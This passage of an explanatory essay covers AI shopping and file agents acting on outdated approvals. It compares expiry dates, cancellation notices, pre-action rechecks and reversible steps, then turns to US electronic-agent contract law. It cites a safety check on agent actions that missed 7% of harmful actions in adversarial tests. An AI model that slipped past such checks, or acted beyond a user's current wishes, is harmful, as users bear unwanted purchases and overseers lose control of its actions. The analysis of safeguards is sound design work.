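An expiry date is the simplest remedy. To see its downside, suppose many people tell an agent to buy a coffee machine when the price drops far enough. Such a drop comes once every 20 days on average, and people lose interest at an average rate of once every 60 days, independently of the price. Without an expiry date, the agent eventually buys for everyone, and the chance that a given buyer has lost interest by then is (1/60) / (1/60 + 1/20), or one in four.

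If the instruction expires after 14 days, the chance that the agent buys anything is 1 − exp(−14/20), or about 50%. The chance that it makes a purchase the person still wants is ¾ × (1 − exp(−14/15)), or 45.5%. The expiry prevents about four in five unwanted purchases, but also about two in five wanted ones.

Another remedy is for the agent to announce the purchase and leave time to cancel it. Suppose the agent waits a day after giving notice, the offer is still open then in 70% of cases, and 80% of the people who have lost interest cancel in time.

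| Out of 1,000 instructions | Wanted purchases | Unwanted purchases | No purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry, no notice | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Expiry after two weeks | 455 | 48 | 497 |
| One day's notice, no expiry | 525 | 35 | 440 |

With these numbers, notice does better than expiry on both counts, but only because most people respond. If people canceled 13.6% of unwanted purchases, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, 151 unwanted purchases would go through. The cancellation rate would probably be closer to 13.6% for an agent that sends such notices all day. Notice also doesn't work for sneakers that sell out in three minutes.

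A buyer who doesn't answer such a notice has already agreed once, unlike the Reaper's operator in the drone scenario. It would still be sensible to ask the buyer again when the sum is large or the approval is old.

Software can recheck the facts just before it acts without needing the user's attention, and some products already do some of this. Anthropic's auto mode checks the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before it lets an agent upload code there. A similar check, comparing the folder with a list of its contents from Monday, would have helped the web designer. The payments protocol rechecks the price and the basket, but it can't recheck what the shopper wants.

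These checks slow the work a little and sometimes stop things that should go ahead. At the payroll company Gusto, about one session in ten includes a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as proof that the checks are useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the blocks were correct. The checks also miss some harmful actions. In deliberately difficult tests that the AI safety company Apollo Research designed to find weaknesses, auto mode missed 7% of harmful actions even after improvements. The rate in ordinary use should be lower.

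If a step can be reversed, the user can still cancel it after the agent has acted. An agent can move a folder to the trash for 30 days instead of deleting it, or leave an email as a draft. Reversible purchases often cost more. Suppose a hotel room costs $170 without a refund or $200 with free cancellation. The refundable room is cheaper on average if the chance of canceling is above 15%, because 0.85 × 200 is 170. For a traveler whose plans change once every 90 days on average, the chance passes 15% when the agent books more than about 15 days ahead.

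Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can take back a salary summary once a contractor has read it, so an agent should check the recipient list immediately before sending or ask for approval again.

### Whom the purchase binds

Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew at the time what the programs were doing. An AI agent that buys sneakers on a shopper's earlier approval can therefore bind the shopper to the purchase, even if no person chose the moment and the shopper was asleep.

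The official comments on the act treat such a program as a tool, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The act's drafters mainly had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act more independently, and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

The act includes a narrow rule on errors. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. They must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have benefited from it. The typical case is a customer who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website and gets no page to check the order. A shop can generally keep such orders from being undone by adding a confirmation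 page, even though customers often click through these pages.

The rule refers to a mistake by an individual. If the shopper's own agent misreads the instruction and orders the wrong size from the shop's computer, no individual has made a mistake in dealing with the shop, so it is doubtful that the rule applies. Ordinary contract law, including its rules on mistake, would then apply. The shopper might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, depending on their agreement.

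If the agent in such a dispute paid €260 against a limit of €250, the payments protocol's signed mandate would show that it had exceeded its permission and that somebody had failed to check. But if the purchase was within the limits, the mandate would help the shop prove that the shopper had agreed.

A purchase made on a stale approval is harder to undo than one caused by a typing error, because the shopper meant the instruction when they gave it on Friday. OpenAI says Wallet preserves card protections for eligible disputes, but a buyer who has changed their mind usually has no grounds for a dispute. The shopper with two pairs of sneakers therefore depends mainly on the shop's return policy.
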